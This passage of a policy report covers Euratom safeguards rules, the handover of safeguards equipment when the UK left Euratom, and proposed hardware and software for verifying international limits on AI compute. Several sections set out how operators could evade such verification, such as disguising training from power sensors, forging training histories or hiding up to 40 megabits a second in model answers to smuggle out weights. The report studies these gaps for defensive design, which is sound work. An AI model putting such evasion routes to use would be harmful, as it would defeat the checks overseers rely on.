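Early design has a drawback, because equipment can age before anyone uses it. Lahti and Mustonen expected to install safeguards instruments around 2023 and start disposal in 2024. Disposal is supposed to continue until the 2120s, so if each generation of cameras lasts 15 years, the plant will need about seven generations. Ingegneri and colleagues expected both the instruments and the process to change, for instance to handle new fuel types, and asked for enough flexibility to switch methods with little effect on licensing or operations. It therefore makes sense to design in the parts that last, such as ducts, mounting points, power and spare space, and to choose the cameras as late as possible.

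### What Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 requires

At Olkiluoto the parties did this before EU law set out the early steps. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) now sets them out for new plants. An evaluation had found that the 2005 rules were becoming less effective, which the European Commission attributed mostly to technological progress and developments in the nuclear sector. Under the new regulation, a plant legally counts as an installation from the planning stage. The definition of an installation names encapsulation plants and geological repositories, and each type has its own questionnaire.

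| Deadline | What the operator must declare |
|---|---|
| As soon as it has defined the main design options | A preliminary description, to the Commission and the member state |
| No later than its first application for a construction licence | Available information on owner, operator, location, purpose, type and capacity |
| Whenever it modifies the notified design, unless otherwise agreed | Significant changes to that early information |
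| As soon as it decides, and at least 20 days before work starts | Significant changes to purpose, type or layout, especially to access routes to nuclear material |
| At least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives | The complete technical description |

The preliminary description is the most important of these. Commission inspectors have six months to send their first observations on a declaration, so if an operator submitted the complete description at the 200-day deadline, the inspectors' comments could arrive less than three weeks before the fuel. That deadline is barely earlier than the IAEA's old six-month rule for design information, which had proved too late.

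The regulation is weaker on the details that determine where a camera should go. Operators may include drawings of expected material flows in their early information, but they don't have to. The articles on declarations require them to provide information but don't require them to reserve space or lay cables. The Commission sets surveillance measures later, in a decision for each plant that follows arrangements agreed with the operator, and it should try to adopt that decision before operations start. The preliminary description goes to the Commission and the member state, so the Commission would have to involve the IAEA promptly if both bodies wanted shared equipment in the design.

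Some developers see an advantage in starting safeguards review early. Newcleo submitted its small reactor design for Euratom's review before applying for a French licence, which it expects to do by the end of 2027 (World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review*).

Payment rules could discourage other operators from designing in shared equipment. The Commission reimburses operators at cost for special services it requests, but only under a signed agreement, and it won't pay for work done before signing. An operator that the Commission asks to add ducts for inspectors' cables therefore has a reason to settle the price before the builders pour the concrete, when both sides may still be unsure what equipment the plant will need.

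## What happened to the shared equipment when the United Kingdom left Euratom

Euratom stopped applying safeguards in the United Kingdom at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, after 48 years. Its inspectors left behind cameras, seals, radiation detectors and a laboratory, and some of this equipment was at sites that the IAEA also inspected. The United Kingdom took ownership of the equipment, and the IAEA had to work with a new partner at those sites.

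### From the notice to the handover

Euratom safeguards had covered every civil nuclear site in the UK since the country joined Euratom in 1973 (Sudakovova, 2019, *BREXATOM*). The IAEA inspected UK sites under an agreement with the UK and Euratom that took effect on 14 August 1978. As a nuclear-weapon state, the UK had volunteered for these inspections, and the IAEA could visit only the facilities the UK made available.

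On 29 March 2017, Theresa May, then prime minister, gave notice that the UK would leave both the EU and Euratom. Silke Goldberg, a lawyer specialising in European law and nuclear power, called including Euratom a political decision and not a legal one, because Euratom is a separate legal body and the referendum question had not mentioned it. Leaving meant that Euratom, one of the three parties to the IAEA agreement, would have no role in the UK, so the UK needed a new agreement with the IAEA and its own safeguards regime.

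The UK had little safeguards capacity of its own, because it had transferred its authority over safeguards to Euratom. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety and security in Great Britain, had a safeguards team of six.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2017 | The UK gives notice that it will leave the EU and Euratom |
| 7 June 2018 | The UK and the IAEA sign a new safeguards agreement and additional protocol |
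| 14 November 2018 | Negotiators agree a draft withdrawal agreement that includes terms for the equipment |
| 24 January 2020 | The UK, the EU and Euratom sign the final agreement |
| 31 January 2020 | The UK leaves, and a transition period begins |
| 31 December 2020 | The transition ends, and ONR takes over from Euratom |
| 1 July 2021 | The EU publishes the accounts that set the value of the equipment |

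The UK originally expected to leave Euratom in March 2019. It planned to have a new computer system for tracking nuclear material by the end of 2018, so that the system could run alongside Euratom's for a few months. It also had to train inspectors and negotiate new nuclear co-operation agreements with other countries. The later departure and the transition period gave the UK another 21 months to prepare.

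The extra time also removed the risk that the UK would leave before the transfer of the equipment was settled. In March 2018 the government told a House of Lords committee that it would ensure that all necessary safeguards equipment "will be in place". But the terms for taking over Euratom's equipment had no legal force until both sides had ratified the withdrawal agreement. If the UK had left in March 2019 without a ratified agreement, Euratom would still have owned the cameras installed in British plants, and the UK would have had to negotiate for them separately or buy replacements.

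### What became British property

Article 84 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (the Withdrawal Agreement, 2020) gave the UK ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment on its territory at the end of the transition period. In return, the UK had to reimburse the EU for the equipment's value and take over the related rights, liabilities and obligations.

Annex V lists the categories of equipment. The text was already in the UK government's *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, the version it put to Parliament in March 2019. It names Sellafield, Dounreay, Sizewell, Capenhurst and Springfields, and adds other reactors, research sites and medical facilities. The categories are:

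- metal and fibre-optic seals, and the readers for them;
- digital and analogue surveillance systems;
- gamma and neutron detectors, scanners for fuel rods and assemblies, balances and load cells;
- the instruments in an on-site laboratory at Sellafield;
- computers, servers and the equipment that sends data out of the plants, including cables, battery packs and a router for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection across a public network.

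The laboratory was the hardest of these to replace. It had a mass spectrometer, which measures the proportions of different isotopes in a sample, and X-ray instruments that measure how much uranium or plutonium a solution contains. It also had gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets where analysts handle radioactive samples through built-in gloves.

Annex V does not list individual items. The Commission had to send the UK a final inventory when the transition ended. Deciding ownership by location and date is easy for a fixed camera but harder for a portable detector that inspectors carry between countries. The annex reduces this problem by referring to fixed installations and their related devices.

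The transfer covered only Euratom's own property. Annex V does not mention equipment that belonged to the IAEA or that the two inspectorates had bought together, so its ownership would have depended on the arrangements between the IAEA and Euratom. If those arrangements were unclear, the UK could not know exactly which equipment it was acquiring.

### A price taken from the accounts

The Withdrawal Agreement required the UK to pay the equipment's value in the EU's consolidated accounts for 2020, but did not give an amount. The Commission would tell the UK the figure after the accounts received final approval.

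The EU prepares its accounts under international public-sector standards, according to the European Commission's *Annual accounts 2020* (2021). Under such standards, an organisation normally records equipment at its original cost, less a share for each year of its expected life that has passed. For example, if Euratom had bought a detector for €80,000 at the start of 2017 and expected to use it for eight years, the accounts would value it at €40,000 at the end of 2020, when half of that life had passed. A €24,000 camera from 2011 with the same expected life would be worth zero in the accounts, even if it still worked.

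This formula prevented a difficult negotiation. Suppose a new detector would cost the UK €110,000, including installation, while Euratom could gain only €20,000 by removing the old one and using it elsewhere. Both sides would prefer any price between those figures to removal, so they could argue at length over which price to choose. Using the book value of €40,000 avoids that argument. Euratom kept the accounts that determined the price, but published accounting standards left it little room to inflate the value of a few detectors.

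The formula also gave Euratom a reason to keep investing before it left. Without reimbursement, an inspectorate that expected to leave in two years would lose most of the value of any new camera. Under the formula, it would recover any cost it hadn't yet written off. Repairs would not normally qualify, because organisations usually treat them as running costs.

The gloveboxes at Sellafield may have had little book value, but they could be expensive to dismantle if plutonium had contaminated them, and the UK took over the obligations that came with them. A buyer could therefore pay nothing for an item and still lose money on it.

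The accounts appeared on 1 July 2021, so the UK owned the equipment for six months before the basis for the price was public. If the UK paid later that year, the payment would fall within the period covered by the UK government's *EU Finances Statement 2021* (2022). The EU bills the UK for its debts under the agreement, and the Treasury pays most of these debts from its own budget, according to the UK government's *European Union Finances Statement 2024*.

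### Keys, seals and data links

A new owner may be unable to use a camera such as the NGSS model, because it encrypts its pictures and accepts instructions only from users with valid certificates. Article 84 and Annex V do not mention cryptographic keys, certificates or passwords, so the technical staff had to settle what happened to them.

Euratom could safely give ONR a camera's public keys, but sharing the private keys that decrypt its pictures could be unsafe. If Euratom used the same private key for cameras in several countries, ONR would have been able to read pictures from Germany or France. It would be safer to issue new keys for each British camera and record the change. At a site shared with the IAEA, IAEA staff would need to be present if anyone had to open the equipment.

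Seals pose a similar problem. If a Euratom inspector had put a metal seal on a container in November 2020 and a British inspector had removed it in February 2021, ONR would have needed Euratom's reference images to check the seal. Euratom could have supplied them, or inspectors from both bodies could have replaced the seals together before the handover. Joint replacement would have been more work, but ONR would not have had to rely on Euratom's records.

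Equipment that transmits data holds many of its old owner's settings. A router set up to reach Luxembourg is useless to ONR until someone changes its destination. Annex V also includes a "time and domain controller", a computer that keeps the clocks on a network in step and typically checks who may log in. Unless someone removed the Commission's accounts from it, former users might still have been able to log in to British equipment. A change to the clock could also mean that the times in a camera's record no longer match those in a seal's.

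The IAEA would also have lost its data feed from any plant whose data reached Vienna through Luxembourg or over a shared connection, unless someone had built a replacement beforehand.

### Software, contracts and staff

Annex V transfers computers but does not mention programs such as RADAR or iRAP (which Euratom owns jointly with the IAEA). The UK could argue that the right to run a program was one of the "rights" associated with a computer under Article 84. But a right to use the installed version would not necessarily include updates, access to the source code or a seat on iRAP's Change Control Board. If a company owned the software, its consent might also have been necessary.

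The same uncertainty affects maintenance. A warranty for a single detector could pass to the UK with the detector, but Euratom could not divide a service contract that covered cameras across the EU unless the contractor agreed. Without that agreement, the UK would need its own contract.

Annex V names one contract, an agreement of 25 March 1994 between Euratom and British Nuclear Fuels, the company that became Sellafield Ltd. The contract appears under the laboratory equipment. The UK and Euratom promised to make the legal arrangements needed to release Euratom from its obligations under the contract. A treaty cannot normally cancel a company's rights, but it helped that the British state owned Sellafield Ltd.

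The transfer included no staff, so ONR had to recruit and train its own, and its safeguards team grew from six to 26, according to ONR (2022). Some of the new staff would have had to learn to use instruments that Euratom had chosen for its inspectors.

The IAEA also had to reconsider whom it was sharing equipment with, because ONR, like Japan's regulator, belongs to the state under inspection. Replacing Euratom with ONR should have required a new Joint Use Arrangement for any instrument that ONR and the IAEA shared, even if the hardware had not changed.

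### ONR's first year

ONR reported that it had enabled the UK to meet all its international safeguards obligations in 2021. It regulates operators under the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, which also require it to report on the regime each year, as in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2022*. The *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* still describes ONR as the state authority for safeguards.

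ONR was judging its own work. The government also commissioned an independent review of the law that governs ONR. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021/22* (2022) reports that the review found ONR effective in all five of its regulatory purposes, including safeguards. The review is better evidence than ONR's own verdict, but it covered the whole regulator, and safeguards was the newest and one of the smallest parts of ONR's work.

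Article 81 of the Withdrawal Agreement requires the UK's regime to match Euratom's in "effectiveness and coverage", but it is hard to tell whether it does. ONR counted 56 safeguards interventions in 2021/22, each a check of one legal requirement, and one inspection can include several. To match the almost 2,500 days that Euratom spent on verification in the UK in 1992, each of ONR's 26 staff would have had to spend about 96 days a year in plants, and some presumably did other work. The British nuclear industry had shrunk since 1992, so the UK may not have needed as many days. But these figures do not show whether the new regime would detect a diversion as reliably as the old one.

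They also leave open whether the IAEA lost any evidence during the handover. The UK's new agreement with the IAEA was signed two and a half years in advance, which protected against a legal gap. But a camera could still have been off for an afternoon while technicians changed its keys, even if the UK met all its obligations. A second device that recorded throughout would have covered the time the camera was off.

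The UK also took on the cost of the regime. The energy ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* (BEIS, 2021) describes rules that let ONR charge fees for its safeguards work. A country that leaves a shared inspectorate must therefore pay for staff, computer systems and laboratory work every year, as well as once for the equipment.

### Terms settled early and terms left to the staff

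| Matter | Agreed in advance | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Passes to the UK when the transition ends | The final inventory |
| Price | Value in the EU's 2020 accounts | The figure itself |
| Contracts | The UK takes over associated rights and obligations | Release from the 1994 contract; suppliers' consent |
| Keys and passwords | Not mentioned in Article 84 or Annex V | New certificates, keys and accounts |
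| Data links | Hardware passes to the UK | New destinations, and keeping Vienna connected |
| Software | Not mentioned in Article 84 or Annex V | Rights to use and update it |
| IAEA access | New agreement signed in 2018 | Sharing arrangements for individual instruments |

The negotiators settled the legal and financial questions and left most of the technical ones open. This probably did little harm, because the technical staff had known one another for years and had until the end of 2020 to work out the details. The same approach would be risky for parties on worse terms, because the questions left open determine whether an instrument can keep producing trustworthy data.

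The signed Withdrawal Agreement, as published by the UK government, lets an arbitration panel make binding rulings on disputes and impose financial penalties. This process would suit an argument about price, but it would be too slow for a camera that had stopped working because nobody had its new keys. The panel can take 90 days to decide whether a party has complied with an earlier ruling, and the IAEA hopes to detect a diversion of spent fuel within that time.

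Conditions were unusually favourable. Both sides supported the IAEA and wanted the instruments to keep running. The UK already had nuclear weapons, so a short gap in monitoring at a British plant was less alarming than one in a country that had promised never to build them. Euratom also kept some protection for its members' material in the UK. Under Article 83 it can require that this material go to its supply agency or to stores that the Commission can supervise, so it doesn't have to rely on the British regime indefinitely.

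If the UK and Euratom had been on bad terms, the UK could have kept the hardware whatever the treaty required, because the equipment was in British plants. Euratom would have held the keys, the software and the reference images for seals, so each side would have had something the other needed. The IAEA could have lost its evidence while they argued.

The UK and Euratom agreed to keep co-operating. Their *Agreement for Cooperation on the Safe and Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2020) allows them to work together on safeguards, training and buying devices, but doesn't oblige either side to help the other with a particular camera. Its definition of "equipment" covers items on an export-control list, such as reactors and enrichment plant, but not inspection instruments.

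It does, however, cover a lapse in IAEA safeguards on either side. The side affected must promptly conclude an equivalent agreement with the IAEA. If it can't, it must apply equivalent safeguards of its own, and if that is also impossible, the UK and Euratom must arrange them together.

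## Proposals for monitoring AI compute under an international agreement

The United Kingdom and Euratom had working instruments to divide, but no comparable equipment is in place for AI compute because no treaty lets one government's inspectors monitor another's data centres. Researchers have described in detail what such inspectors would need to check, and in 2026 several of them tested parts of the equipment needed.

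An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During *training*, chips adjust the weights as they process data. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips several months. During *inference*, chips use the finished weights to answer users' requests. A thief could copy the weights onto a few disks and run the model without paying to train it. Any monitoring scheme therefore has to collect evidence about the chips without exposing the weights.

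### Chips, training runs and declared workloads

The most detailed account of what to verify comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They adapted a framework that the IAEA uses, and it starts from declarations, as nuclear safeguards do. Operators would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The scheme would cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. The party doing the checking, which they call the verifier, would then have to answer four questions:

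- Did the declared work really run, with the declared model, data and code?
- Did that work follow the rules, for example by using a model that had passed a required safety test?
- Did the declared chips also do something else?
- Does anyone have a large group of chips that they haven't declared?

An operator that wanted to cheat would do so where the verifier was least likely to detect it. If the verifier had a 95% chance of catching a violation under three of these headings and a 20% chance under the fourth, its chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 20%.

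A common example of a rule is a limit on the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses such a limit as a stand-in, because nobody yet knows how to write a precise rule for safe development. Suppose an agreement required approval for any run above 10²⁵ operations. If 10,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An operator could declare two separate 15-day runs, each under the limit, so the verifier would need to know whether the second run started from the weights that the first had produced. The verifier therefore needs evidence of what the chips were doing, as well as a count of chips and days.

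Locating chips that are already in use may be harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the facilities for only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Satellites can reliably find a facility that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

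New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from the time they are made until they are destroyed. If dangerous models come to need less compute, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first measure to fail, because a few hundred chips can fit in an ordinary building.

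Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it has several ways to check their use.

| Method | What it measures | What it could reveal about the operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation | Which software, model and data a chip used | Little if the chip is secure, almost everything if it isn't | Limited versions in commercial chips |
| Network tap | Data entering or leaving a data centre, or passing between chips | In the most careful design, the amount and timing of traffic | Design and simulation |
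| Power sensor | Electric current or power that a chip draws | When chips are busy and whether they are training a model | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Camera | Movement of people and equipment | The layout and staffing of the site | Common for ordinary security, proposed for verification |
| Secure enclosure with its own processor | Data going into and out of a chip or server, and attempts to open the housing | Little, if the analysis stays inside | Proposed |
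| Re-running work on a trusted cluster | Whether the declared model and inputs give the declared result | Model weights and users' data, if the cluster leaks | Software prototype, with the cluster still proposed |

### On-chip attestation

An AI chip could sign a record of its own work, much as a safeguards camera signs its pictures. This process, called *attestation*, depends on two security features. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. *Confidential Computing* lets several parties give encrypted data to one agreed program, which processes the data without showing them to anyone, and the hardware then signs a statement of which program ran. With both features, a chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. The verifier could also run a secret safety test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material.

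NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced forms of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Treaty verification would require records to be complete as well as genuine, because an operator might otherwise present a signed certificate for every permitted job and delete the records of other jobs. Baker and colleagues outline a way to prevent this with secure boot that the operator can't switch off, but it is only a design.

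Today's chips may not be secure enough for a verifier to rely on their signatures. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related functions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier also has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives this as the main drawback of an otherwise fast approach. The drawback would be serious between the United States and China, since each would have to rely on signatures from chips that the other's companies might have designed.

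A related feature, offline licensing, makes a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a signed permit. Undeclared chips would soon become useless. Whoever issues the permits could also shut down a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Network taps

A tap copies the data passing along a cable, so it can collect evidence without help from the AI chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed a "digital perimeter" that would record a fingerprint of all the traffic of a group of chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, developed this idea into a design for a gateway device on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

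When a user asks a model a question and gets an answer, the gateway would compute a *hash* of each message, a short code that changes completely if even one character of the message changes. It would send only the hashes to the verifier, and the operator would store the messages. Months later, the verifier could choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching messages to a protected facility, where computers would test whether the declared model gave those answers. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have about a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of records.

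The two sides don't need a processor that both trust. A passive glass splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier uses a similar splitter to check the operator's part of the device.

Some parts of a network message must contain random numbers, and whoever chooses them could use them to hide information. The operator and the verifier therefore each commit to a number before either reveals theirs. The device combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result. For example, if the operator commits to the bit 1 and the verifier to the bit 0, the device uses 1 because the bits differ. If the bits matched, it would use 0.

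The gateway would make it hard for an operator to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, though it would not stop the work itself. Some data could still leak out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips, all used for inference, could hide up to about 40 megabits a second in the model's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer, but the gap is too large to ignore. The verifier could close most of it by re-running the declared work exactly.

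They tested the idea in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to handle that speed, since engineers have already built similar filters for fast networks. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has built one yet. The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the building, so somebody has to check for other cables and radio transmitters.

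Taps between the chips in a data centre would give the verifier more direct evidence, since they could record part of the calculation. Baker and colleagues note that complete coverage would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. The taps would also reveal far more information to the verifier, and they work only if the traffic between chips is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys.

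### Power sensors

Training and inference draw current in different rhythms, partly because training repeatedly pauses to update the weights. A verifier can measure this with a probe clamped around the supply cable, without touching the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) collected 930 recordings of undisguised work and 680 of disguised work, each five seconds long. Their program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model it hadn't met before. Against one disguise it hadn't learned, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

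Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method meant to detect undeclared work without anticipating how it might be disguised. The verifier first records the chip's supply current while it does only the declared work, then raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles those recordings. Kimpson attached a probe to one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. On the test day, the program divided the recording into overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm if three of any five consecutive windows looked unlike the earlier recordings. Kimpson had hidden 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, between stretches of declared inference. The program detected all of them, typically after three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

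Those are strong results for a first test, but the test used a single chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights, and the hidden training was not tuned to evade the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run uses many at once, but nobody has tested whether this would still catch work spread thinly across a data centre.

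The check also depends on an accurate initial recording of permitted activity. If the verifier forgets to record some of it, the mistake is obvious because the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly when that activity occurs. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work the verifier knows is training, which exposes some of these failures but not all. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip runs during the recording. Operators of nuclear plants could cause a similar problem by miscalibrating a scale before inspectors started copying its signal.

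Power records can also support simple bookkeeping, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. For example, an operator might declare work that should take 6,000 chip-hours, while the sensors show that its chips were busy for 10,000. The operator would then have to explain the other 4,000. The estimate of 6,000 will have a margin of error, so a small amount of undeclared work could go unnoticed.

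A power trace reveals much less than the data on a network cable, but it can still expose sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers inferred a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU. Amodo Design, which supplied the H200 for both studies, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* for using such technology between the two countries. Its interest in the field's success is a reason to have someone else repeat the measurements on other equipment.

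### Cameras and secure enclosures

A camera can show whether anyone has removed chips, opened a cabinet or unclipped a power sensor, though it can't distinguish training from inference. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof cameras. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other methods and cite the IAEA's cameras as a precedent. Data centres already have security cameras, but these would be a weak basis for verification because the operator could alter the record, as a nuclear plant operator could with its own scales.

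*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate *guarantee processor* that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea in a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers both chips with the system built in and existing chips that engineers would modify.

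The guarantee processor could analyse sensitive data inside the housing and send out only the conclusion that a job was allowed. It could also block a forbidden job, which would combine verification with enforcement. As with offline licensing, a fault or a hostile command could then stop a legitimate business. The verifier would also depend on the processor to report correctly, so both sides would need to examine its design and manufacture.

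An AI chip is harder to enclose than a camera because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat, needs very fast connections to neighbouring chips, and has to come out for repair when it fails. Cankaya and colleagues mention TamperSec, a project to protect AI hardware from physical tampering, but they list enclosures among proposed solutions. The 2025 papers likewise describe a development programme rather than a product.

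### Re-running work on a trusted cluster

The most direct way to check a declared workload is to repeat part of it. The verifier chooses a random section of a training run, or a sample of a model's answers, and reruns it with the declared model, code and data. If the results match, the declaration is probably true. These samples are small compared with the full workload, so the verifier needs far fewer chips than the operator.

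This raises a secrecy problem, because the verifier's computers would have to process the operator's weights. Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster* that both sides guard. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so that it can rely on the results. The operator controls the room around them, supervises the staff and blocks all communication except a short result such as "pass". The operator would still risk a bribed guard or a hidden transmitter, but companies already accept that risk in their own data centres.

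Rounding makes an exact match difficult. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, the result rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together in a *batch*. Many engineers have therefore treated small differences as random noise, in which a dishonest operator could hide information or extra work.

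Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when they used the same model of chip, software, number format and batch size. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of NVIDIA chip, and demonstrated a prototype on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. With such a program, a verifier would not need to own or trust the operator's type of chip.

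If the operator added an undeclared request to a batch, the rounding in the other answers would often change, so exact checking could reveal extra work as well as false answers. It would miss some added requests, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. The emulation is also slow, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using the chip. Emulation could settle a disputed sample, but routine checks would need real chips.

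The prototype covers inference, but a verifier also has to check training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, replaying parts of a training run takes little computation compared with mathematically proving the whole run, but it gives only statistical assurance. An operator might also invent a training history that passes a partial check. Baker and colleagues list tests against such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

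### People as a source of evidence

Baker and colleagues estimate that it will probably remain possible to circumvent devices on or near the chips until research makes substantial progress. They therefore add three methods that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These could start quickly because none needs new technology. Building a large model still involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini.

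A state could limit the risk of leaks by using a small, loyal team, and AI systems that write software will reduce the number of people it needs. But the risk of leaks also protects the monitoring devices, because an operator would need engineers to alter thousands of power sensors or replace a chip's design, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

### Who would own and inspect the equipment

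Most of this work deals with instruments and defers questions about institutions. Baker and colleagues explicitly do not consider which organisation should do the checking. They want all parties to use the same simple, open designs, examine them together and perhaps develop them jointly. Such joint design wouldn't settle who owns or maintains a sensor once it is in a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that is closer to joint-use equipment, because one device contains parts that each side relies on and both can check what passes through it. They assign the parts to the two sides but don't discuss a shared legal owner.

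Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, in which the verifier can demand access to a suspect site. The comparison doesn't distinguish a joint team from inspectors sent by one rival to the other, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator worried about espionage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, argues that an ideal scheme would protect both sides' most important secrets.

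Some proposals name a model for the institution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for an International AI Agency that would set safeguards standards, share benefits and conduct inspections, after a period of trial audits at data centres. It is cautious about the timetable, noting that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Robinson's 2025 plan is faster, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), with the United Nations convening such an agency by 2028 and talks between the United States and China starting immediately. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the design of an institution to future research, but suggests learning from existing international bodies.

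The existing body used for comparison is nearly always the IAEA. Baker and colleagues also mention the arms-control agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other directly. The IAEA shares instruments with Euratom at European plants, and each body reaches its own conclusions, but these comparisons don't include Euratom. It is unclear whether any other AI proposal has drawn on Euratom. The omission is understandable, because the states that founded Euratom chose to pool part of their authority, whereas the proposals mostly concern rivals. But both settings raise the question of how two bodies can rely on one sensor, and European inspectors have worked on it for more than thirty years.

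### The diplomatic position in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments promised another exchange in or by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these commitments covers inspections, chip registries or monitoring equipment in data centres. Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for notifying each other of incidents,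 not comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

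## Applying the European rules to a data-centre monitor

No data centre has a shared monitor yet, so testing the European rules on AI compute requires a hypothetical case. Suppose two rival governments agree to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts, and to let each other check their largest sites. At one site with 50,000 AI chips, the host government's inspectorate and the rival's share a workload meter, and neither trusts the other's claims.

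Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, analyses a similar bargain between the United States and China in which one jointly governed secretariat does the checking. Using two separate inspectorates is closer to the European arrangement and lets each government reach its own conclusion. The site and the meter are hypothetical, and the adapted rules are inferences from nuclear practice unless a source is named.

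### A 2% error at a site of 50,000 chips

The meter has a clamp around the power cable of each server, or 6,250 clamps at eight chips per server. A sealed unit uses their readings of electric current to estimate how many operations the chips performed and to check whether the work resembled what the operator declared. Kimpson demonstrated the check on a single chip but did not try to count operations, so an accuracy of 2% for the count is an assumption and may be optimistic.

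Each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an NVIDIA H100, and averages 40% of that. In a day the site performs

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

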